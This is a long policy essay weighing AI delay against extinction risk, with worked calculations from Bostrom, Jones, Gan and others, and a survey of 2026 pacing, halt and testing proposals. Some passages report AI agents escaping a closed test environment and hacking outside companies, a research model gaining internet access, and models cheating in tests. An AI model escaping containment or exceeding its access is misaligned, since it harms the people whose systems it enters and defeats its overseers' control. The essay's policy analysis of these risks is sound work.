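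Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed Bostrom's idea further in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), which describes three ways one technology can reduce the risk from another. It can make the dangerous technology safer, as laboratory containment does; protect people from the effects, as vaccines do; or replace the dangerous technology, as solar panels do when they replace coal plants.

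Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, offers a version that appeals more to optimists in *My techno-optimism* (2023), which he wrote partly in response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin agrees that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it usually does a lot of harm. But he thinks people should deliberately favour technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as better vaccines, air filters that remove viruses, and software that is mathematically proved to be free of certain flaws. He calls this defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. The "d" can also stand for "decentralised", because he doesn't want one government or company to control the defences.

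An air filter is easy to classify because hardly anyone could use it to hurt people. A model that finds software flaws is much harder to classify because attackers and defenders want the same ability. Buterin, who shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology, recognises that better defences may not be ready in time for very powerful AI. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years in an emergency.

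Where people can't choose the order in which technologies arrive, they can sometimes choose who gets one first. Releasing a model to software makers first, much as OpenAI began with vetted partners for GPT-5.6, could give them time to find and fix flaws. If open models follow within four to seven months, that is enough time for a browser maker that sends out updates every few weeks, but it may not help a hospital whose scanner no longer gets updates from its manufacturer.

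## Weighing a delay against a loss that cannot be undone

The most serious case for slowing AI rests on the risk of irreversible loss, above all human extinction. People can still benefit later from a technology they delay, but extinction would end all future benefits, including the technology's own. People who make this argument conclude that avoiding even a fairly small chance of extinction justifies a guaranteed delay.

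### The people who die waiting

Optimists have a strong reply in Bostrom's (2026) *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. For people who die before a delayed cure arrives, the loss is as permanent as if AI had killed them. Delaying Golden Rice and closing nuclear plants probably caused deaths in the same way.

About 62 million of the world's 8.3 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.75 percent. If AI would eventually prevent all these deaths, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points to save more living people, on average, than it lost. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold would be 0.075 points. These thresholds would be the same if cures arrived ten years after AI, because a one-year delay would still make them a year late.

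Irreversibility alone doesn't settle the matter, because people can't undo deaths caused by a delay or by a fatal AI system. But extinction would also prevent all future generations from living, and people who choose to wait can still change their minds next year, which they couldn't do after launching a fatal system.

### A worked example

Suppose people can launch a very capable AI system at a single moment. In reality they would probably introduce it gradually, but a single launch makes the arithmetic easier.

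In a simple example, everyone has 40 years left to live, at a welfare of 1 a year, and a successful AI would double that to 2. Launching now is worth 40 × 2 = 80 to each person if it goes well and 0 if it kills everyone. Waiting a year and then launching successfully is worth 1 for the year of waiting and 39 × 2 = 78 for the rest, or 79 in total. Each person loses 1 by waiting if the launch would have gone well anyway.

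If the risk of extinction at launch is 10 percent, launching now is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72 on average. If waiting a year changes the risk to q, waiting is worth 1 + (1 − q) × 78 on average. This is more than 72 only if q is below about 9.0 percent, so the year of waiting has to remove about a tenth of the risk.

Now suppose that a successful AI also gives everyone alive at the launch another 1,000 years at a welfare of 2, which is worth 2,000. The main drawback of waiting is then the risk of dying before the launch, since one year at the lower welfare makes little difference. If a person's chance of dying during the year is m, waiting is better for that person when 1 + (1 − m) × (1 − q) × 2,000 is more than 1,800.

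| Person | Chance of dying during the year | Waiting pays if the risk falls from 10% to below |
|---|---|---|
| 20-year-old | 0.07% | 9.99% |
| Average person | 0.75% | 9.4% |
| 85-year-old | 10% | 0.06% |

The prospect of a very long life therefore makes waiting easier to justify for most people, because they will probably live to see the launch and have more to lose if it fails. But an 85-year-old who wants to live as long as possible should oppose almost any delay. Long lives also make never launching a much worse choice. Never launching is worth 40, so launching is better in the original example only if the risk is below 50 percent. With 1,000 extra years, launching is better at any risk below 98 percent.

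The next case returns to ordinary lifespans and counts future generations. It assumes humanity will otherwise last another 5,000 years at its present size. A successful launch now is worth 10,000 per person alive today, and a successful launch in a year is worth 1 + 9,998. At a 10 percent risk, waiting is better if it brings the risk below 9.992 percent. A reduction of less than a hundredth of a percentage point is enough, because we would lose one year of higher welfare by waiting and thousands of years through extinction.

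Optimists can answer that waiting has its own dangers, such as an engineered pandemic that AI could have stopped. If the year of waiting carries a 0.1 percent chance of extinction from something else, the risk at launch has to fall below 9.90 percent for the delay to be worthwhile. That reduction is still small, but about 12 times as large as before.

A delay can also make AI itself more dangerous, and Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. Development might move to less careful countries or secret military projects, or chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause and cause a sudden jump when it ends. If the risk rises from 10 to 12 percent, waiting in the original example is worth only 1 + 0.88 × 78 = 69.6, which is worse than launching now.

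People usually won't know in advance whether a delay will raise or lower the risk. Suppose it will either lower the risk to 8 percent or raise it to 12 percent. In the original example, waiting makes sense only for someone at least 76 percent sure that it will lower the risk. If 5,000 years of future generations are counted, being just over 50 percent sure is enough. Counting future people makes whether the risk rises or falls matter far more than the time lost, but it does not automatically favour delay.

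### Astronomical waste

Bostrom made the best-known argument about future generations in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The argument at first seems to favor hurrying, because if people could eventually settle the Virgo supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, every second of delay would mean about 100 trillion fewer potential lives.

But he concluded that a utilitarian who counts all these lives equally should care about safety far more than speed. Suppose civilisation could last L years. A delay of d years loses a fraction d/L of its value, and lowering the extinction risk by Δp saves a fraction Δp, so the delay is worth it if Δp is larger than d/L. Since galaxies last for billions of years, L might be a billion, and lowering the risk by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of up to 10 million years.

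The philosopher David Thorstad challenged this kind of reasoning in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). He pointed out that people who avoid extinction this century still have to avoid it in every later century. Suppose each century has value v and the same extinction risk, r. Humanity can then expect to last about 1/r centuries, so surviving this one is worth v/r. Eliminating a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by f × r, which is worth (f × r) × (v/r) = f × v. Eliminating all of this century's risk (f = 1) would therefore be worth only v, the value of one century.

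If the risk is 10 percent per century, for example, lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth ten years of civilisation rather than 10 million. Getting the larger number requires assuming that humanity is living through a short "time of perils", after which the risk falls to almost nothing and stays there. According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, he examined three arguments for this assumption and found none convincing. One is that humanity will become wise enough to handle its power, a claim he thinks nobody has stated precisely.

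Thorstad's criticism is convincing against anyone who treats a future of billions of years as certain, but it has much less effect on the case for a short delay. At a risk of 10 percent per century, humanity can expect about 1,000 more years. With 1,000 years instead of 5,000 in the worked example, waiting is better if the risk at launch falls below 9.96 percent. So someone can reject astronomical values and still accept a year's delay to reduce the risk by 0.04 percentage points.

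### Clancy on pausing science

In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy compared a world in which science continues normally with one in which it stops for a year. Stopping would leave people permanently a year behind in health and income. But Clancy assumed that biology will at some point make engineered pandemics possible, and stopping would delay that dangerous period by a year.

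He took his estimates of the danger from a forecasting tournament. The median biology expert gave a 1 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.01 percent. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the experts' estimate equals about a million expected deaths a year, and the superforecasters' about 10,000.

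Clancy found that the returns to science were strongly positive, even after subtracting the expected damage from new pandemics, as long as he set aside the possibility that civilisation might end. Once he included it, the answer depended on which forecasters he believed and how much he valued the distant future. This is good evidence for the optimists' view that slowing all of science would usually be a mistake, but weaker evidence about AI, because the possible harm and the possible benefit may both be much larger.

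### Jones on how much risk is worth taking

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, examines how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. In its simplest model, using AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. Jones, an economist at Stanford, chose the 1 percent only as an illustration.

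The rule is to keep using AI as long as δ × v(c) is less than g, where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans' choices about risk and money suggest that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to them. They consume about $40,000 a year, so v(c) is about 6. If g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent, people should stop using AI when v(c) reaches 10.

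How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra wealth stops making people better off, which economists call the curvature of utility. In one version, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. The value of life then rises so slowly that people should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a 33 percent chance of extinction. In another version, which economists also consider realistic, welfare is 7 − 1/c, where c is 1 today. People should then stop after 4.5 years, becoming 57 percent richer and accepting a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, people should not use AI at all in either version.

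Wealth matters so little in the cautious version because welfare is given by the formula 7 − 1/c. Welfare is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would make people only a sixth better off. Ordinary growth would bring some of that improvement anyway.

Jones's second model makes the risk a single gamble, taken when people first adopt AI. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

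| Effect of successful AI | Each doubling adds equally (approximately) | Welfare is 7 − 1/c |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% |
| 10% growth, and the death rate halves | 57% | 29% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% |
| Infinite consumption, and the death rate halves | 95% | 30% |

In the cautious version, halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, makes far more difference than infinite wealth. Longer life doesn't lose its value as quickly as extra money does. The optimists therefore have a much better case for taking risks when they promise cures rather than prosperity.

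Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI extends life. With infinite consumption and the cautious formula, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't extend life, but rises from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves the death rate, because so many future people would live longer.

That 91 percent is a good reason to check Jones's assumptions. He treats a 10 percent chance that everybody dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of people, though he acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse. His main calculations also leave out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include safety progress during a pause. In August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had hidden some cases in which pausing was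 best.

### When faster growth is safer

Most of these calculations treat staying at the present level of technology as safe, or nearly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner questioned this in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). If the world already has dangerous technology, such as nuclear weapons, staying at the present level prolongs the danger. A 1 percent yearly risk of disaster compounds to a 63 percent chance over a century.

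They distinguish this state risk, which builds up with time, from transition risk, which comes from developing something new. Suppose society moves through levels of technology at speed s, and each level takes a year when s is 1. If the state risk is a per year, the state risk at each level is a/s, so going faster lowers it. If every experiment carries the same transition risk whenever it happens, going faster doesn't change the total transition risk, so the overall risk falls.

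But people who hurry may make more mistakes. If the transition risk at each level grows in proportion to speed s, the total risk per level is a/s + b × s, which is lowest when s is √(a/b). For illustration only, the table uses a state risk (a) of 1 percent and a transition risk (b) of 0.25 percent at normal speed.

| Speed | State risk per level | Transition risk per level | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
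| Half | 2.00% | 0.13% | 2.13% |
| Normal | 1.00% | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| Double | 0.50% | 0.50% | 1.00% |
| Four times | 0.25% | 1.00% | 1.25% |

In this example society should go faster than normal, but not four times as fast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that when hurrying adds risk in this way, the safest speed can have a limit, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk (quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026). The December 2025 version of their paper concludes that the safest speed "may easily be high".

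They also expect richer societies to spend more on safety because, as in Jones's model, life becomes more valuable as people become wealthier. Risk might then rise and later fall, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, and growth would bring the safer period closer. Thorstad objected that an earlier version, by Aschenbrenner alone, made consumption the source of the danger, whereas the most worrying risks come from new technology. The later paper connects risk to the level of technology, which answers part of this objection. But people still have to spend the extra wealth on safety, and competing companies and governments may not.

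This is the best theoretical support for the optimists in the literature on extinction risk. It refutes the idea that slower progress is always safer, and it is a serious objection to a permanent halt to all technology. It applies less directly to pacing AI, because the 2024 paper is about speeding up every sector equally. Slowing only frontier AI would leave people free to make better vaccines and secure their computers in the meantime. Whether that would make the world safer depends on how much of the present danger only more advanced AI could remove.

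### Bostrom on the best time to launch

More than twenty years after *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considered the same choice from the perspective of people already alive. He compared superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left without superintelligence and an average of 1,400 with it if it doesn't kill them, because their yearly risk of dying stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that AI kills everyone, so it does for any x below 97 percent. If AI adds only 20 years, the limit drops to 33 percent.

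These limits apply when the only alternative is never to launch. Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while safety research lowers the risk by a constant proportion each year. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the much lower rate afterwards, and r is the rate at which the risk falls, then in this model people should launch once the risk is down to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 8 months. If it falls by half each year, the best wait is 2.6 years. If it falls by only a hundredth each year, it is best to launch at once, because people would gain too little from waiting.

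These waits are short partly because of how Bostrom models death. To give people 40 more years on average, he assumes that 2.5 percent of them die every year. But the 170,000 deaths a day he cites amount to only about 0.75 percent of people a year, since most people die late in life. Using the lower rate in his formula makes the waits considerably longer.

| Yearly fall in a 20% risk | Best wait if 2.5% die each year | Best wait if 0.75% die each year |
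|---|---|---|
| By a hundredth | None | None |
| By a tenth | 8 months | 11 years |
| By half | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |

The 11-year figure is a little too high, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age. The calculation still supports much longer delays than Bostrom's tables suggest, even without counting anyone not yet born.

Bostrom also expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a very capable system and before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself. In one scenario, the risk falls by 70 percent a year for about four months, then by 25 percent a year for a year, and slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best pause lasts about 1.3 years and roughly halves it. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build such a system quickly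 and then be ready to pause before deploying it widely.

He adds that the best launch date differs from person to person. Those who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. If governments give extra weight to the worst off, as many people think they should, that is a reason to launch sooner.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in the present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, so he thinks his own interests favour caution. Binder (2021) found in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that people who care only about their own survival should accept even larger risks than humanity as a whole should. Both can be right, because the self-interested choice depends on how high the risk is now and how fast it is falling.

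Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view overall. Someone who quotes his 97 percent as an acceptable level of risk is therefore quoting one part of an unfinished moral calculation.

### Learning before it is too late

So far, waiting has helped because researchers use the time to make AI safer. It can also help people learn whether AI is dangerous at all. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a technology that is either good or bad, when nobody yet knows which. People can learn about it by waiting or by using more of it, but they can't take back what they have already introduced.

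Suppose a technology has an 80 percent chance of bringing a benefit of 10 a year and a 20 percent chance of doing damage of 30 a year, in either case for ten years. Introducing it fully now is worth 10 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30) = 20 on average. If people will learn which is true by waiting a year, they can introduce it only if it is good, and waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72. If they learn nothing and introduce it a year later anyway, it is worth 9 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30) = 18.

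If people can learn only by using the technology, they can introduce a tenth of it in the first year. If it is good, they gain 1 that year and 90 in the years after. If it is bad, they cannot undo the damage, which is 3 a year for ten years. The average is 0.8 × 91 − 0.2 × 30 = 66.8, which is much better than introducing all of it at once.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is similar. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company may scale up the technology by a given date. The regulator raises the cap as evidence of safety comes in and holds it steady if the evidence is bad. The regulator doesn't know what the company knows, and the company may gain more from success, or suffer less from failure, than everyone else. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives society the best guaranteed result across all the ways a company might learn and all the risk-loving preferences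 they consider. If the company wants to go slower than the cap, it has a reason to wait for information, and its caution also benefits the public.

The paper also proves that, among the rules with this guarantee, only this one would never give a regulator reason to switch to a better one later. The result supports pacing over both full speed and a fixed halt, but it assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap and that people can survive the early mistakes they learn from. The paper doesn't estimate how high the cap should be for AI.

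### How much safety a delay can buy

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies how much a delay helps. He models the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Following the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, he assumes that at full speed this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI.

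Gan divides the risk into that of having the current model and that of moving to a stronger one, much like Trammell and Aschenbrenner's state and transition risk. Safety research reduces both. An extra month of research is worth m × A − w, where m is the proportion of later risk that the month's research removes, A is the total risk still ahead, and w is the risk of spending another month with the current model.

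At the start, m is about 0.086, A is 1.386 (which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe) and w is 0.002. A month's pause then lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent, and a year's pause to 40 percent. By month 16, a pause with the usual amount of safety research does more harm than good, because the current model has become dangerous to keep running and little of the danger is still ahead.

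The drop to 40 percent, however, is an assumption. The AI Futures Project had judged that a particular safety regime would lower the risk by that much, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match. He also calculated that if safety research achieves nothing, one rule that slows development by a year raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer living with dangerous models.

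He also asked whether a regulator can guarantee limits on both the monthly danger and the delay. In his scenario, the danger may not exceed about 5 percent a month, and no advance in AI may come more than a year late. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as he assumed, no rule can meet both limits. If it is at least 69 percent as productive, the developer can meet both by using all its computing power for safety research for a year and then following its original schedule a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so it needs only an eighth of it for development and can use the rest for safety.

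At 69 percent productivity, this plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received from AI over five years, although they get nothing for the first two and a half. If Gan's assumptions are even roughly right, that loss is small compared with cutting the risk from 75 to 8 percent. An optimist who rejects the conclusion has to dispute the size of the risk or the usefulness of the research.

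### How little anyone knows about the inputs

Estimates of the risk vary widely. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent, a group of forecasters who gave 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and the AI Futures Project's estimate of 75 percent. These estimates cover different events and periods, and all are judgements that nobody can check against a record of earlier superintelligent systems. Lowering the estimate from 75 percent to 5 can change Bostrom's advice from waiting several years to launching at once.

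People know even less about how much a delay lowers the risk. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Researchers can count how often a model cheats or ignores instructions in tests, but nobody knows how to convert those results into a chance of extinction. Amodei's view that researchers could use extra time better now than in 2023 is plausible, but he has no number either. The effect also depends on what people do with the time. A developer that spends a 90-day wait preparing its next training run may gain very little safety.

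Whose lives should count is partly a moral question, so evidence can't settle it. There are positions between counting only people alive today and counting trillions in distant galaxies. Someone who counts only the next 100 years, at the present population, would value a successful launch in the worked example at 200 instead of 80. Waiting a year would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from 10 percent to below 9.6 percent. Counting today's children and their grandchildren is therefore enough to cut the required reduction from about 1 percentage point to 0.4.

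## Choosing between pacing, halting and regulating

Nobody can measure the danger well enough to calculate how long a delay should last. Readers can still work out what people would lose under a proposal by asking what it withholds, from whom, for how long, and what would end the restriction.

| Proposal | What it withholds | From whom | For how long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A duty to report incidents | Nothing but some staff time | Developers | As long as the law lasts | Repeal |
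| Compulsory testing before release | New models | The public | Until testers finish | A pass |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a much stronger model to build the next one | Its developer | 60 to 90 days at first | The date |
| The ban that Sanders and Casar want | Superintelligence | Everyone under American law | Permanently | Repeal |

The optimist argument is a strong objection to a permanent ban but a very weak one to a duty to report incidents. Most of the current dispute is about proposals between the two.

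### Pacing

In July, employees including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". The letter says that the world may need "the option to buy time", and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. It asks only for the tools to slow down and doesn't propose a particular speed, so granting the request would not yet take anything from anyone.

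A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face and at least one other company, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had long supported moving fast, said afterwards that the industry might have to pace itself to give society time to prepare. Amodei worries that similar but more capable agents could take over computers across the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

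LeCun blames poor engineering. If he is right, the developers need better engineering, and somebody should check that they have it before they run stronger agents. So his diagnosis is a fair objection to panic, but it also supports some regulation and perhaps extra time to improve the engineering.

Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, as supervisors do at some banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of AI progress. Third, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states, especially China. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to make models safe.

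During the waiting period in Amodei's November essay, a developer could still sell its newest model. He would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially. This is the detail to look for in any bill, because an agency that can extend the wait repeatedly can turn pacing into a halt without a new vote.

He is mainly trying to control recursive self-improvement, and outsiders now have some evidence about how far it has gone. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

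The estimate is rough. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models. Readers also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster.

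Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if overall progress really has doubled, AI must be speeding up researchers' work by much more. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve about two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes these matter equally, so the work has to speed up by the square of that increase, or 4 to 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find, which brings her guess to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally put the speedup at about 12 times.

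A waiting period would deny researchers the part of this speed-up that the newest model adds over the previous one.

Some people doubt that the loop will run away. Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that no explosion is imminent, and Smith (2026) suggests in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that whether one happens may be the wrong thing to argue about. If Naam is right, a waiting period prevents less harm than Amodei hopes, but researchers also lose little by waiting for a model that would hardly have helped them.

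### How much a waiting period would slow AI

During a wait of 60 to 90 days for each new model, developers would carry on working with the previous one, so the delay would be shorter than the wait itself. If they instead stopped work completely for 75 days after each generation, and each generation took four months to build, three generations would take about 19.5 months instead of 12.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much shorter. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the median estimates, which assume that the rule started in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model.

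| Length of each wait | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes how far this falls short of Amodei's own recommendation and links the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Lifland's group estimates that the postponement will delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though it thinks that figure is slightly too low. Amodei said, however, that the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

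These results have wide margins of error, but they give a sense of what optimists would lose. At LeCun's figure of 0.6 percent a year, a five-month delay would leave productivity about a quarter of a percent lower. That is a small loss, but the loss of life could be much greater. If the delayed AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, about 2 million people would die during a four-month delay who could have been saved. Someone who supports the waiting period should be willing to say that the added safety justifies losses of that size.

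### Going slower to get there sooner

Some supporters of pacing want AI to advance quickly. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, adapts a military saying: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

Slower development could produce more progress overall, because a bad accident might set AI back further than any planned delay, as the Fukushima accident did for nuclear power in Germany. Suppose developers going at full speed make one unit of progress a year, with a 20 percent chance each year of an accident so bad that governments ban further work for five years. On average they work for five years and then stop for five, so they make half a unit a year. Developers going at 80 percent speed, with a 5 percent chance each year of such an accident, work for 20 years on average before a five-year stop. They make 16 units in 25 years, or 0.64 a year.

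In this example, the slower developers do better as long as their yearly chance of an accident is below 12 percent. They would do worse if going slower hardly reduced accidents, or if governments ignored the accidents. But an optimist who cares only about how much intelligence humanity ends up with can support pacing on these grounds, without giving any weight to extinction.

The practical weakness of pacing is that its supporters haven't agreed on what it is. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) prefers pacing to a pause, because a country that stops may have to start again from a worse position. But he complains of pacing that "no one knows what that means". Opponents can therefore attack plans that nobody supports, and supporters can promise benefits that no actual rule would bring. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers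 in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of ability.

A government could make developers wait, limit how much computing power they use for AI research, or block models that become more capable without becoming safer. Lifland prefers limits on research computing, partly because regulators don't yet have the science to judge whether a particular model is safe enough.

### Halting

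Of the three options, only a halt literally fits the charge of capping intelligence. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, makes a careful case for one in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would forbid systems that combine high levels of intelligence, generality (competence at most kinds of task) and autonomy (acting without supervision). He thinks such systems would replace people instead of helping them, and that nobody knows how to control them. He would allow AI that is very strong in only one or two of these respects, such as a program that predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any biologist.

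Aguirre answers the optimist argument by saying that narrower tools could bring most of what people want from AI, including new medicines. Under his proposal, collective intelligence would keep growing while one kind of machine stayed off limits. The loss would be much smaller than under a ban on better AI in general, but it wouldn't be zero. Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP with general-purpose models, and nobody knows how long mathematicians with narrower tools would have taken.

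Others would make the halt conditional. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports building it. The signatories range from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

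These conditions make the halt temporary in principle, but the statement doesn't specify who would decide when scientists agree. If the consensus had to include both LeCun and Yampolskiy, it might never come. A supporter of a conditional halt should be able to describe evidence that would persuade them to lift it, such as a reliable way to read a model's goals from its weights. If no evidence would persuade them, they are asking for a permanent halt and should defend that position.

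The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is more detailed. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce it, and people could keep using today's AI. Scher and colleagues think the treaty would work with current technology but acknowledge that governments don't yet have the will to sign it.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China turned out to be determined to race regardless, American developers would start again, going as slowly as they could without losing. This plan explains what would end the halt better than most proposals do, because it also covers failed negotiations.

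The political scientist Francis Fukuyama has also proposed a treaty. LeCun answers calls to control superintelligence in advance by comparing it to the jet engine. He wrote in a 2024 post that nobody in 1925 could have made long-distance passenger jets safe, because nobody had invented the turbojet. Flying became safe through decades of careful engineering, without a treaty against jets.

He is right that engineers usually learn safety by building things. But they learned much of it from crashes, and after a crash other people are still alive to investigate. Aviation is also strictly regulated, and airliners need official approval before they carry passengers. So the comparison is a good argument against a permanent halt, a weaker one against pacing, and no argument against testing AI before release.

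Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reported that several speakers close to the industry said at The Curve, a conference in October, that society might want to set a fixed limit on how intelligent AI systems may become. The event's rules prevented him from naming the speakers, who gave few details. Newton suggests that a limit might apply to how much computing power a system can use, how many copies of itself it can run, or which models a company can release. He adds that no country could enforce such a limit alone and that the current American government opposes the idea.

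Optimists are therefore right that some of their opponents want to cap intelligence. But that description doesn't fit Amodei or most of the employees' requests, and applying it to all of them hides a large difference in what humanity would lose.

### Regulating

Most regulation slows AI development less than people on either side assume. A developer can write an incident report while its researchers keep working. An audit takes some staff time, but it delays a model only if the developer has to wait for the result.

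Testing models before release delays public access, but it need not slow development. Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months and an agency takes 30 days to test each one. The public gets each model a month late, but still gets four a year. Meanwhile, the company's researchers can use the untested model to build the next one.

The delay grows if the agency has too few staff. If developers submit six models a year and the agency can test only four, the queue grows by two a year. After three years, six models are waiting and a new one faces a wait of 18 months. A law meant only to check models would then have slowed their release considerably. This is a reason to look for a deadline and a budget in any bill that requires testing. It is also a reason for optimists to want a well-funded agency.

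The consequences of failing an evaluation also matter. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework in which the evaluator can't block a model, while Anthropic wants the government to be able to stop or reverse a release, as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls these sharply different answers and points out that most of what OpenAI's plan would need doesn't exist yet. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also asks for regular public reports on each developer's risks and for reviews by independent evaluators, which go further than current state laws.

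Under OpenAI's plan, a bad result can at most hurt the developer's reputation, while under Anthropic's it can keep a model from everyone. Amodei wants clear procedures to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", a phrase that fairly describes what happened to Anthropic in June. Lifland also supports the power to block models but expects disputed judgements to be unavoidable.

Amodei also wants states to be free in most areas to pass stricter rules than Congress does, and developers to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed every regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points. Liability doesn't block AI in advance, so it fits the optimist argument better than any licence. But it works badly for the worst accidents, because nobody can sue after human extinction, and a company can't pay for damage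 far beyond its own value.

Some restrictions on AI are small. For example, OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. If the time horizon of AI doubles every 3.6 months, an 11-day delay makes it at most about 7 percent shorter than it would have been.

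OpenAI's 11-day pause to repair its containment was strictly a halt, but it would be odd to say that it capped human intelligence. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to start again, a drawback that a legal requirement could avoid.

### Who gains power

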